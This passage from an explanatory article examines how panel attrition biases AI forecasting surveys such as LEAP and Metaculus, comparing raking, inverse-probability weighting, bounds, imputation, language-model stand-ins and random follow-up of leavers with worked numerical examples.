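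Weighting is still worthwhile in that case, because the unweighted mean is wrong by almost 10 points. But weighting can make an aggregate worse. Suppose the 30 sceptics left because the year's results had changed their minds. If they now believed 70%, the true mean would be 62%. The unweighted 56.7% would be about 5 points too low, and the weighted 50% would be 12 points too low. The weighted mean would be further off because it would use the remaining sceptics to represent people who were no longer sceptical.

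### Raking on LEAP

LEAP uses raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until their weighted traits match known totals. Murphy and colleagues match the experts to the institute's initial pool of invited experts on experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top AI lab. They also give computer science, economics, industry and policy each a quarter of the total weight.

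Raking adjusts one trait at a time. People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as among those invited, so the first step could halve their weights and raise everyone else's by about a fifth. That might also raise the share of lab employees from 8% to 9%. The next step would double the lab employees' weights to reach their 18% target, which would move the share with ties to effective altruism slightly off its own target. Raking cycles through all the traits until the shares settle.

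LEAP uses raking because its categories allow 6,144 combinations of traits, far more than the panel has experts and too many to handle separately. Raking needs only the total for each trait. The table compares the first wave's respondents before and after weighting.

| Characteristic | Target | Unweighted respondents | Weighted respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
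| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

Reweighting almost removed the two largest imbalances. It gave respondents with ties to effective altruism about a third of the average weight of other respondents, and lab employees a little over twice the average weight of everyone else. The share with a postgraduate degree moved slightly in the wrong direction, but the other corrections outweigh this.

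### Why the results barely moved

Murphy and colleagues measured how much weighting changed LEAP's forecasts by dividing the change in each expert median by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. In all three waves, the typical change was zero, and at least half of the changes were between −0.09 and 0.01 standard deviations. A few individual results moved noticeably. The largest change was −0.38 standard deviations, which would be a fall of about 11 percentage points on a question where experts' answers had a standard deviation of 30 points.

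This could mean that selection was harmless, because the experts who joined had much the same views as those who didn't, or that it affected the forecasts through differences the weighted traits don't capture. Two policy researchers of the same age, with the same employer and the same degree, can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. If the one who expects it sooner is more eager to join, weighting on those traits won't correct the imbalance. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they used might not capture all the variation in opinion.

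The small changes after reweighting are weak evidence that attrition is harmless, because reweighting moves the mean only by the change in a group's share times the gap between that group's average and everyone else's. Weighting cut the share of respondents with ties to effective altruism by 16 percentage points. If those respondents gave probabilities 10 points higher than everyone else's, the mean would fall by only 1.6 points. Giving lab employees more weight could offset some of that fall if they also expect fast progress.

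Most of the disagreement among LEAP's experts also seems to be within groups. The four professions gave similar forecasts, but a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Weighting by profession can't correct an imbalance between those two quarters if both contain the same mix of professions. LEAP's results therefore show that its published medians don't depend much on the recorded traits, but not whether people with different opinions were equally likely to join.

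### Weights for attrition

Murphy and colleagues built these weights to correct for experts who never accepted the invitation. The weights could also correct for some attrition, but only if the institute recalculates them from each wave's respondents. If half the lab employees left, for example, raking those who remained back to 18% would make up for both the employees who never joined and those who left. Weights fixed at the first wave would make up only for those who never joined. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of Waves 8 and 10 mention neither weighting nor attrition, so it is unclear from them whether the later results include such a correction.

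Other panels are more explicit about how they weight responses. Pew Research Center adjusts the weights of all active members of its American Trends Panel to match the US population, to correct for both people who never joined and members who gradually dropped out. A weighting memo from the American National Election Studies (ANES), which survey US voters, recommends separate weights for each combination of waves analyzed together. On LEAP, that would mean one set of weights for everyone who answered Wave 8, to estimate what the panel thinks now, and another for the 264 who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8, to estimate how opinion has changed.

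### Earlier forecasts as a weighting variable

A weighting variable corrects attrition bias only if it is related both to who stays and to what people now think. If older panelists are much more likely to stay but predict the same arrival date for AGI as younger ones, weighting by age leaves the average unchanged and makes it less precise. Pew Research Center (2018) compared raking with two other methods on more than 30,000 online interviews and found that the choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method.

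A person's earlier forecast is probably a better basis for weighting than age or profession, because it records the opinion the organiser is worried about losing. It also reflects differences that nobody thought to ask about. The two policy researchers above look identical on every trait in LEAP's list, but their first forecasts would distinguish them.

It is less certain how closely an old forecast predicts a new one. Most participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer to LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040, but one level is a large step, the difference between a technology as important as electricity and one as important as agriculture. Old forecasts will also become less predictive over the years. An organiser can slow this by using each person's most recent answer instead of their first, or by averaging their answers to several related questions so that one careless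 answer has less effect.

Research on other panels gives good reason to use more than demographics when predicting who stays. Frankel and Hillygus (2013), in *Looking Beyond Demographics*, studied an online ANES panel in which 32% of those who completed the first wave didn't complete the fifth. Education, race and language helped to predict who left, but people were also more likely to leave if they had made negative comments about the first wave or had joined only for the money. In a separate face-to-face panel, people whom the interviewer had rated as cooperative were more likely to stay.

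Participation records are useful too. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026), a review for the NIMLAS project, describes past participation as a very important predictor of future participation. In one of its examples, from a long-running US panel called the Health and Retirement Study, members who named a contact who could help the study find them had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher in 2018 than members who didn't, and 28.1 points higher in 2022. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from using the contacts and how much from the kind of person who provides one.

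LEAP has similar information, including how long panelists take, how much they write and which waves they have missed. But all this evidence is about who leaves, and a weighting variable also needs to be linked to current opinion. A panelist who joined for the $2,000 may well leave early without expecting AGI any later than the others do. The argument for using earlier forecasts is that they are linked to current opinion, but it is still unknown whether they also predict who leaves AI panels.

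The institute could test its weighting variables on answers it already has. It could weight the people who completed Wave 8 by age, profession and so on, then check whether their *Wave 1* answers averaged the same as everyone's Wave 1 answers. In the example, the stayers' first forecasts averaged 46.7%, while the full group's averaged 40%. Weights based on a trait unrelated to optimism would leave that gap and fail the test. Weights based on the first forecast itself would pass automatically, so they should be tested on a different question from the same wave. Even weights that passed might not correct for people changing their minds after Wave 1.

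### Adding a fresh sample

New recruits can reveal some changes of opinion that are missing from the panel's own records. *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models* (2025) combines raking with a refreshment sample, a new sample drawn from the original population after some of the panel has left. The method allows leaving to depend on both current and earlier opinions, as long as the two effects don't interact.

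Suppose 200 panelists were evenly divided a year ago on whether AGI would arrive by 2035. Since then, 30 have switched from no to yes and 10 from yes to no, so 60% would now say yes. But people who would now say yes have an 80% chance of staying on the panel, and people who would now say no have a 40% chance. Of those who stay, 75% would say yes. Reweighting them to match last year's even split lowers this only to about 70%, because leaving depended on what people think now.

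A refreshment sample would show the correct 60%. The organiser could then rake the stayers to match both last year's even split and this year's 60%. This would also recover how many people had switched in each direction, which the new sample alone can't show.

Recruitment is the weak point for an AI panel. Few of the experts on LEAP's recruiting lists took part, and those who accept invitations in 2027 may differ from those who accepted in 2025. If AI news had drawn in a more worried or more excited group, raking the remaining forecasters to match the new recruits would introduce a new bias.

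### The cost in precision

Weighting makes an aggregate depend more heavily on fewer people. The effect is small in the main example, where the 60 stayers have an effective sample size of about 53. LEAP's two largest corrections, for effective altruism and lab employment, would together reduce the effective sample size of 300 experts to about 245 if the two traits were unrelated.

When few members of a group remain, reweighting makes the aggregate depend heavily on each of them. Suppose all 50 optimists stay but only two of the 50 sceptics do. Each of those two gets a weight of 25 and holds a quarter of the total weight, so the panel of 52 has an effective sample size below eight. If one sceptic moves from 30% to 50%, the aggregate rises by 5 points.

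Such weights build up gradually in long panels, because a forecaster's chance of still being in the panel shrinks with every round. After eight rounds, a forecaster with a 95% chance of staying at each round has a weight of about 1.5, and one with an 80% chance has a weight of about 6. Small errors in the estimated chances also compound from round to round.

Organisers often trim the largest weights to limit this. In the example with two sceptics, a cap of 5 would give a mean of 63%, compared with 68% unweighted and 50% with full weights. If the missing sceptics think like the two who stayed, 50% is correct, so the cap makes the mean steadier but leaves most of the bias. The ANES memo recommends choosing the cap to balance the variance of the weights against the accuracy of the estimates. An AI panel can't measure the accuracy of its AGI forecasts, so its organisers would have to use their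 judgement.

If both remaining sceptics leave, there are no sceptics left to reweight. The organiser could merge them with a similar group, such as people who had given slightly higher forecasts, but that assumes the two groups now agree. No profession in LEAP is close to losing all its forecasters, but only about two dozen first-wave respondents worked at top AI labs. If half of them left, the rest would need about four times their natural weight to make up 16% of the panel.

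### A platform that knows little about its users

A forecasting platform can do a simple version of inverse-probability weighting using only its record of every forecast its users have made, even if it has no data on their ages or professions.

Metaculus could divide everyone who forecast on the general AI question in late 2021 into three equal groups by the date they predicted, then count how many in each group have recently updated or reaffirmed their forecasts. The numbers below are invented.

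| Date given in 2021 | People then | Still active | Weight | Average date now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 100 | 30 | 3.3 | 2029 |
| 2035–2050 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2031 |
| After 2050 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 2036 |

The average date from the 60 active forecasters is late 2030 without weights and 2032 with them. Although forecasters with early dates were three times as likely to stay, weighting moves the average by only about a year because the three groups' current dates are close together. It also reduces the effective sample size from 60 to about 49.

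Metaculus could improve the estimates of who stays by including how often people updated while they were active and whether they still forecast on other questions. Weights based on past accuracy are meant to improve the forecast, not to restore the original group. Metaculus would also have to drop its usual recency weights or adjust for them, since they could cancel the correction by favouring whichever group had updated last.

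Choosing which group to restore is harder. LEAP has a list of invited experts to match, but Metaculus is open to anyone, and the people who forecast in 2021 weren't a representative sample of any wider population. Someone who joined in 2025 has no 2021 forecast, so they aren't in the table, although they may know just as much. The weighted figure would therefore estimate what the 2021 forecasters think now, which is more useful for checking a trend than for replacing the Community Prediction. If the Community Prediction were now ten years earlier than in 2021 and the weighted figure only six years earlier, people joining and leaving would be a likely explanation for much of the difference.

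## Can the missing forecasts be inferred?

An organiser can try to estimate what each absent forecaster would predict now, or at least put limits on it, instead of reweighting the forecasters who remain. Narrower estimates need stronger assumptions about the people who left.

### Assuming nothing about the leavers

In the example of 100 forecasters, the 60 stayers average 56.7%. If the organiser assumes nothing about the 40 leavers, all of them could now say 0%, or all could say 100%, so the mean for the whole group could be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the group has left and a probability can vary by 100 points. Recruiting more people or questioning the stayers more carefully wouldn't narrow it.

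This range is too wide to show which way opinion moved. The group's mean was 40% in the first round, so it could have fallen by up to 6 points or risen by up to 34.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) argues that election polls should report this kind of uncertainty as well as sampling error. It proposes a total margin of error, the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which includes imprecision and bias. Suppose the 100 forecasters were a random sample of a larger group of experts. The usual margin of error for the 60 stayers' mean would be about 5 points either way. If the organiser published 54%, the middle of the range, the total margin of error would be about 20 points, nearly all of it due to the leavers' missing forecasts.

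For a question about dates, the range for a mean is almost useless. If 40% of forecasters are missing and the possible dates run from 2026 to 2199, the range is 69 years wide. The range for a median is narrower, provided that fewer than half the group has left. If a third has left, the full group's median must lie between the stayers' 25th and 75th percentiles, whatever the leavers now think. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts for 2040 were 30% and 81%, so if a third of the experts left, the range would be about 50 percentage points wide. If more than half the forecasters have stopped following a question, which is possible for the general AI question on Metaculus, the median could be anywhere.

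### Using the range of the stayers' revisions

Engelberg and colleagues suggested a narrower bound, which Clements describes. It covers everyone who answered in either of two rounds and fills in the missing forecasts by assuming that nobody who missed a round changed their mind by more, in either direction, than the people who answered both times.

In the example, every stayer's forecast rose by exactly 10 points, so this bound would be a single figure, 50%. Real revisions vary, so suppose instead that the stayers' changes had ranged from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 25, still averaging a rise of 10. The leavers' average, which was 30%, would now be between 25% and 55%, and the whole group's between 44% and 56%. That last range is 12 points wide instead of 40, and opinion would have risen by at least 4 points.

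The bound is less helpful when a few stayers revise their forecasts a lot, because it allows for every leaver having revised as much as the stayer who revised most. LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 had large revisions in both directions. If a third of the panel were missing, the bound would therefore allow for a fall in the full panel's average, even though the averages of both matched groups rose. The organiser could ignore the most extreme revisions, but that would add another assumption about the leavers.

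The bound can also be too narrow. Clements points out that it may not allow for enough change if people with missing forecasts differ systematically from those who answered both times. For example, if the 30 sceptics who left had moved to 70%, the true mean would be 62%, well above the top of the range. The method also treats a regular forecaster who missed one round the same as a newcomer who had never answered before.

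### Adding a revision to the old forecast

To get a single figure, an organiser can use imputation, which fills in each missing forecast with an estimate. A simple version is

estimated present forecast = last forecast + *b* × (stayers' average revision)

Here *b* is how far leavers are assumed to have moved for each point that the stayers moved. If *b* is 0, the organiser is carrying the old forecasts forward. If *b* is 1, the leavers changed their minds as much as the stayers did. The stayers in the example moved by 10 points, which gives these results:

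| *b* | Optimists who left | Sceptics who left | Mean of all 100 | Median of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 46% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 25% | 48% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The choice of *b* changes the mean by at most 4 points here, because the forecasters who stayed didn't change their forecasts much. If they had moved by 30 points, the choice would have changed the mean by up to 12 points.

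Adding the same number of points or years to everyone's forecast can give impossible answers. A leaver at 95% can't rise by 10 points. Or suppose the stayers' average date was 2045 in 2020 and is 2033 in 2026, and a leaver said 2030 in 2020. Making the leaver's date 12 years earlier too would give 2018, which has already passed. A better method is to shrink the waiting time by the same proportion. The stayers' wait fell from 25 years to 7, so the leaver's wait of 10 years becomes 2.8, which gives late 2028. For probabilities, the organiser can apply the change to the odds instead.

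### Estimating *b*

The organiser can't observe how leavers' views change after they leave, but can look at how their forecasts changed before then. Suppose a panel has answered three rounds and the 40 leavers dropped out after the second. Between the first and second rounds, the leavers raised their forecasts by 3 points on average and the stayers by 6. The estimate of *b* is 3/6, or 0.5.

One pair of rounds gives only a very rough estimate of *b*. If individual revisions typically vary by about 15 points around the average, the 95% confidence interval in this case would be about −0.3 to 1.3, which includes both carrying forward and a full revision. Combining many questions would help, but LEAP repeats only some of its questions, and revisions to related questions about AI tend to reflect the same news. Someone who left after forecasting once provides no revisions.

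People who miss some rounds and then return show how opinions change during an absence. The organiser can compare their change over the gap with the stayers' change over the same period. But the returners may have come back because they were still following the subject. A researcher who left a panel to work at an AI company has probably seen as much news as any stayer, and might have a *b* near or above 1. Someone who lost interest in AI might have a *b* near 0. An average *b* for the whole group would be wrong for both of them, though it could still give the right aggregate.

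### A test with hidden forecasts

Economists can test imputation by hiding real forecasts and trying to recover them. *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters* (Bürgi, 2023) did this with two surveys of US economic forecasters, run by Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. The data covered 50 quarterly rounds from December 2002 to March 2015. Bürgi removed a random 10% of responses, filled the gaps in several ways, and repeated the test 100 times.

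The method Bürgi derived as theoretically optimal starts with how far a forecaster was from the group's average in the previous round. It uses rounds the forecaster did answer to estimate how much of that distance usually remains a round later, then adds the remaining distance to the group's current average. The idea is that forecasters combine their old view with new information, and because much of that information is shared, their differences shrink at a predictable rate. Estimating that rate doesn't require knowing any outcomes, so the method could work for questions about AGI.

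The table shows the typical difference, in percentage points, between the filled-in and real forecasts of GDP growth in the Bloomberg survey. When a method couldn't fill in a missing forecast because the person had also missed the previous round, Bürgi used the group's average.

| Method | Current quarter | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's current average | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
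| Person's previous forecast | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Average plus part of the old distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Carrying forward a forecaster's last forecast worked poorly for the current quarter but about as well as the group's average for two quarters ahead. News between rounds probably changes a forecast more when the event is close. Carrying a forecast forward for a round or two might therefore do less harm on AI questions about the distant future, although results for two quarters ahead are weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

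The share of the distance that remains is a different quantity from *b*. If the share is 0, Bürgi's method gives each leaver the stayers' average, which is the same as dropping the leavers. If *b* is 0, the organiser carries the leavers' forecasts forward. The two methods agree when both quantities are 1, provided the organiser measures distances from the stayers' average in both rounds. Measuring them from the published averages would bring back part of the composition effect, and the aggregate in the example would be 52.7% instead of 50%.

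Better imputation did not reliably produce better combined forecasts. Bürgi used the filled-in surveys to predict GDP growth over the last ten quarters of the data, and the choice of imputation method made almost no statistically significant difference. Ten quarters are too few to rule out a modest effect. The test also covered only people who had made at least 16 forecasts, and in the main version the gaps were random, so it provides little evidence about people who leave early or leave because their views have changed.

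Bürgi also found that many forecasters seemed to take part in both surveys. For current-quarter forecasts from 2009 onwards, the best way to fill a gap in the Bloomberg survey was to use a closely matching forecaster's answer from the other survey. Organisers of AI panels could check whether someone who left has answered another survey or published a forecast elsewhere, although the definition of AGI would often differ.

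### Forecasters who leave and return

Imputation is most reliable for forecasters who come back. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, estimated how often participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters return after missing a survey. Among those who answered at least 75% of the time, someone who missed one survey had a 41% chance of answering the next. Among the rest, the chance was 3%. At those rates, a regular who misses a survey has an 88% chance of answering at least one of the next four, and an infrequent participant has an 11% chance. A missing forecast can therefore be a brief absence for a regular but a probable departure for an infrequent participant.

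Capistrán and Timmermann filled in the missing forecasts of people who left and later returned. They assumed that each person's forecasts follow a gradually changing level plus some random variation. They estimated the size of both with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing values and re-estimating the model. The filled-in forecasts depend on the person's forecasts from before and after the gap. If someone forecast AGI in 2045 before a five-year absence and 2035 after it, this method would put their forecast near 2040 halfway through.

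This helps reconstruct a panel's history, but not the present views of people who are still absent. If someone has made no later forecast, the model's best estimate is the last level estimated for them, which is close to carrying their last forecast forward.

Capistrán and Timmermann wanted complete records so they could use regression to estimate the best weight for each forecaster. In simulations with realistic gaps, filling the gaps this way and then weighting by regression modestly improved on a simple average, except when equal weights were already ideal. On real forecasts of 14 US economic variables, the method did worse than the simple average, probably in part because the regression still had to estimate many weights from short records, and filling gaps adds no new information about who is accurate.

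A method that needed no imputation worked better. It used past outcomes to correct the group's average for bias, and kept the correction only if it improved the fit enough. It beat the simple average for close to half the variables. If a panel has consistently predicted inflation 1 point too high, an economist can subtract something from its next forecast. Nobody knows whether AGI forecasts are typically too early or too late, so they can't be corrected this way.

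### Keeping absent forecasters in the model

Johnson and colleagues developed a method for the ECB's survey that treats a missing forecast as an unknown quantity with a range of possible values, rather than filling in a single figure and treating it as known. The possible values depend on what other forecasters predict.

The model predicts inflation as a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual forecasts, with some remaining error. When someone is absent, it estimates what they might have said from how their forecasts correlate with those of the people who answered. In a simplified case, two forecasters each have a weight of one half, and before the survey the model predicts that both will say 2%, with equal uncertainty. One then says 3% and the other doesn't answer.

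If the two forecasters' forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, the model's estimate of the missing forecast is 2.9%, and the combined forecast is 2.95%. This is the same as raising the weight on the forecaster who answered from 0.5 to 0.95 and giving the remaining 0.05 to the original expectation of 2%. If the forecasts are uncorrelated, the answer of 3% does not change the estimate of the missing forecast, which stays at 2%, and the combined forecast is 2.5%. Dropping the absent forecaster would give 3% in both cases.

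The model also adds its uncertainty about the missing forecast to the combined forecast, which dropping the person would not do. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the missing forecast is still 44% of what it was before the other person answered.

When a forecaster arrives or returns, the model adjusts the constant and the other weights so that the person's forecast can change the prediction but their presence alone can't. The organiser has to choose a starting weight for that person, and Johnson and colleagues tried zero, an equal share, and a returning forecaster's last weight before leaving. After each inflation figure comes out, the model updates everyone's weight.

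### Results on inflation

The test used year-ahead inflation forecasts from 16 forecasters over 99 quarters. Johnson and colleagues used the first 42 quarters to set up the methods and the other 57 to compare them. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical miss, relative to that of a simple average of the available forecasts. The density score compares full probability distributions. It adds up the logarithm of the probability density each method assigned to actual inflation and subtracts the same total for the simple average, so a score above zero is an improvement.

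| Method | Error relative to simple average | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of available forecasts | 1.00 | 0 |
| Carrying forward the last forecast | 1.03 | −8.45 |
| Filling in the person's own average forecast | 1.05 | 2.18 |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 1.13 | −0.86 |
| Johnson and colleagues' method | 0.92–0.93 | 31.94–33.07 |

The figure of 1.13 for weights based on past accuracy may be a mistake. The raw errors in the paper's supplement are 2.068 for that method and 2.069 for the simple average, which would give a ratio of about 1.00.

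The new method reduced the typical error by 7–8%, but its bigger advantage was in describing uncertainty. A density score of 33 over 57 quarters is equivalent to giving the inflation that occurred about 1.8 times the probability density that the simple average gave it in every quarter. The method did worse than the simple average in the middle of the period, then much better during the pandemic and the subsequent rise in inflation, when participation was irregular and outcomes were unusual. The overall result therefore depends heavily on that one episode.

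The method's performance also depends on the correlation between forecasters, which Johnson and colleagues set at 0.99 for every pair in the main test. A correlation of 0.5 gave similar results, but at zero the method's typical error was 13–16% larger than the simple average's. When they expanded the group to 20 forecasters and kept the correlation at 0.99, the improvement in typical error fell to 2–4%.

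For unemployment, the opposite setting worked best. A correlation of zero reduced the error by 30–38% compared with the simple average, whereas results with a correlation of 0.99 ranged from 5% better to 7% worse. Without outcomes, an organiser could not have known that the two variables needed such different settings. Carrying forward did worse than the simple average for both variables, on typical error and the density score.

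### A question with no outcomes

Inflation figures come out regularly, so a model can learn from them how much weight to give each forecaster and how to adjust the forecasts. A question about distant AI may produce no outcomes for decades. Without outcomes, Johnson and colleagues' method can't learn weights, and nobody can check whether the combined range is too narrow.

An organiser could learn weights from AI questions that resolve sooner, such as LEAP's questions about benchmarks, and apply them to AGI questions. This assumes that people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores are also good at predicting events decades away. The organiser would also have to choose a correlation setting without knowing whether AGI is more like inflation or unemployment in this respect.

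It is still possible to infer missing forecasts from correlated colleagues, because people's revisions can be compared without knowing the outcome. Suppose everyone has equal weight, the model expects each person to repeat their last forecast, and every two people's revisions have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*. With *n* stayers, the method then becomes the simple imputation described above, with

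*b* = *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A large group of stayers gives a good estimate of any change common to everyone, so *b* is close to 1 unless the correlation is very low. With 60 stayers, *b* is 0.98 at a correlation of 0.5 and still 0.87 at a correlation of 0.1. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 would put the aggregate at 49.5%.

This formula can make the result look more certain than it is. If individual revisions have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.5, the missing forecasts add less than 1 point to the standard error of the aggregate. With no assumptions about the forecasters who left, the aggregate could be anywhere in a 40-point range. Nearly all of the extra precision comes from assuming that the forecasters who left kept changing their opinions along with those who stayed.

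### Language models as stand-ins

A language model could use information that these formulas ignore. An organiser could give it a leaver's past forecasts and written explanations, plus the news since they left, and ask what that person would forecast now. For example, a sceptic might have written in 2025 that they would not take early AGI dates seriously until AI produced original mathematics. The model could then shift its estimate of that person's forecast more than most in response to the mathematical results of 2026.

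*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on a related problem, filling in answers to questions that people skipped in opinion surveys. It found that the models' performance, unlike that of statistical methods, depended on the survey's topic. It also found that common measures of predictive accuracy were poor guides to how well a model filled in missing answers.

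The 100-forecaster example shows how accurate predictions can make poor replacements for missing forecasts. Ten of the leavers now say 70% and thirty say 30%, so their average is 40%. A model that predicts 40% for all of them has a typical error of about 17 points. A second model that assigns 70% to a randomly chosen quarter of them and 30% to the rest has a typical error of about 24 points. The first model is more accurate, but adding its predictions to the panel gives a median of 40%, while adding the second model's gives the correct median of 50%. The first model's predictions also remove all the disagreement among the leavers.

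*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) compares a language model with established statistical methods at filling in missing answers to a survey about preparing for disasters. The researchers deleted answers in several ways, so that the reason an answer was missing varied. In one version, people with low incomes or from minority groups were more likely to lose answers. In another, people who were less prepared were more likely to lose their answers about preparation, so the deletions depended on the answers themselves. The most severe version deleted a whole block of questions for the most vulnerable respondents, removing 60% of the answers in that block.

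Both projects concern people's opinions or circumstances, not their forecasts. A forecaster's answer can change a lot in a year, and a model inferring the new answer might substitute its own prediction about AI, or the consensus in the articles it draws on. If it did this for everyone who left, the aggregate would move towards the model's answers while appearing to represent hundreds of people.

The Forecasting Research Institute could test whether missing forecasts can be inferred by using the 264 people who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 of LEAP. It could hide some of their Wave 8 answers to the repeated question about AI's impact, then have a model predict them from the same people's Wave 1 answers and explanations. The predictions would need to be more accurate than simply repeating each person's Wave 1 answer, or adjusting it by the average revision among people whose answers weren't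 hidden. To imitate attrition that depends on opinion, the institute could hide mostly the answers of people whose views had changed sharply. Because the institute has already published a summary of the Wave 8 results, it would also have to use a model that had not been exposed to them.

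## What does asking forecasters again achieve?

Re-elicitation means asking people who have already forecast a question to forecast it again. The new forecasts replace guesses about what people now think, but only for those who reply.

### LEAP's first repeated question

LEAP collects one forecast per question and doesn't let panelists update it later, so the institute learns about changes of mind only by asking again. It did this for the first time in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, with the question from the previous summer about AI's importance by 2040. Panelists spread their probability across the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("century") and agriculture is at level 9 ("millennium"). The Forecasting Research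 Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The level that each person thought most likely changed more noticeably. The share of matched experts who favoured "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice went from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%, by spring 2026. However, a small revision can change which level someone favours. For example, a person who moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to 34% and 36% counts as having switched.

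The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. These figures probably include the public, because they are close to what the public's average change would produce. If changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 levels, the public's average rise of 0.07 would put about 15% of people more than one level up and 12% more than one level down. The experts and superforecasters together had an average rise of up to 0.24, which would put about 20% more than one level up and 8% more than one level down.

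The experts' average rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance if their changes varied by about the same amount. LEAP had at most 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 matched panelists were experts. The standard error of their average change would then be about 0.06, or about a third of the rise.

### What the matched panel leaves out

Matching removes the composition effect between the two dates. It also makes the estimate of the trend more precise, because much of the lasting disagreement between panelists cancels out. If people's two answers have correlation *r*, a matched panel of *n* people measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples of *n*/(1 − *r*) people each. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 returning panelists give the same precision as two separate samples of 1,000 people each.

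But the matched panel doesn't show how the people who didn't return have changed their minds. At most 399 experts and superforecasters completed Wave 1, so the 264 who returned are at least 66% of the original group. If the 23% fall in completions that Murphy and colleagues report covers all participants, the public made no more than 1,400 of at least 1,750 completions in Wave 1. That leaves at least 350 experts and superforecasters, so the 264 are at most about 75% of the group.

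Suppose a third of the original experts are missing and the rest raised their forecasts by 0.20 levels on average. The average for the whole original group would still have risen unless the missing third had lowered their forecasts by more than 0.4 levels on average. That could have happened if people left because they had lost faith in AI, but there is no sign of it. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the average rose, but less certain by how much. If the missing experts hadn't changed their forecasts at all, the rise for the whole group would be 0.13 levels.

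There don't seem to be any later repeats yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered subjects such as catastrophes and cybercrime. Wave 10 covered health, growth and life satisfaction. Murphy and colleagues planned to start revisiting old questions in the panel's second year, which began in summer 2026, and gave the Millennium Prize question as an example. Repeating it now would show how much the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has changed panelists' minds, including those who had expected AI to fail at original mathematics.

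### Following up a random sample of leavers

An organiser who can't persuade every leaver to return can choose some of them at random and try much harder to reach those few. In the example of 100 forecasters, 60 stayed and now average 56.7%. The 40 who left now average 40%, but the organiser doesn't know this. The organiser picks 10 of the 40 at random, gets an answer from each, and counts each answer four times:

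estimated mean = 0.6 × 56.7% + 0.4 × (average of the 10 answers)

If two of the ten are optimists at 70% and eight are sceptics at 30%, their average is 38% and the estimate is 49.2%. With three optimists and seven sceptics, the estimate is 50.8%, and the true mean is 50%. Across all the samples the organiser might draw, the estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Dropping the leavers gave an error of 6.7 points, and carrying their old forecasts forward gave an error of 4 points.

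This method doesn't assume that the leavers are missing at random. In an earlier version of the example, the 30 sceptics who left had moved to 70% without reporting it, and reweighting gave 50% when the true mean was 62%. All ten people in the follow-up sample would have said 70%, and the estimate would have matched the true mean of 62%.

The method estimates the median less well when a panel is evenly split. The weighted median is 30% with two optimists in the sample and 70% with three, although the true median is 50%. An organiser with a panel like this should publish the mean or the full spread of answers alongside the median.

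Refusals bring the original problem back on a smaller scale. If the followed-up leavers who reply differ from those who don't, the error on average is roughly

error = (share of panel who left) × (share of the sample who refuse) × (repliers' average − refusers' average)

Suppose 80% of the optimists in the sample reply but only 40% of the sceptics do. About half the sample would then refuse. The repliers would average 46% and the refusers 34%, so the error would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 12, or 2.4 points. That is much smaller than 6.7 points, but the organiser wouldn't know the size of the error. Without any assumption about the refusers, the possible range for the whole group's mean would be 20 points wide, half its width before the follow-up.

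Contacting a few leavers repeatedly is therefore usually better than emailing all of them once. Suppose one email to all 40 leavers brings 10 replies, while repeated personal contact with 10 chosen at random brings 8. If those who reply and those who don't differ by 12 points in both cases, the bias is 3.6 points for the mass email and about 1 point for the smaller sample. The smaller sample has slightly more random error, but its total error is typically about 2.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the mass email.

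LEAP could do this for at most $15,000. Between about 86 and 135 experts and superforecasters completed Wave 1 but not Wave 8. The institute could choose 30 of them at random and offer each $500, three times an expert's usual fee, to answer only the question about AI's impact. If all 30 replied, uncertainty about the rest of the missing group would add only about 0.05 levels to the standard error of the average change.

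### Reminders and payment

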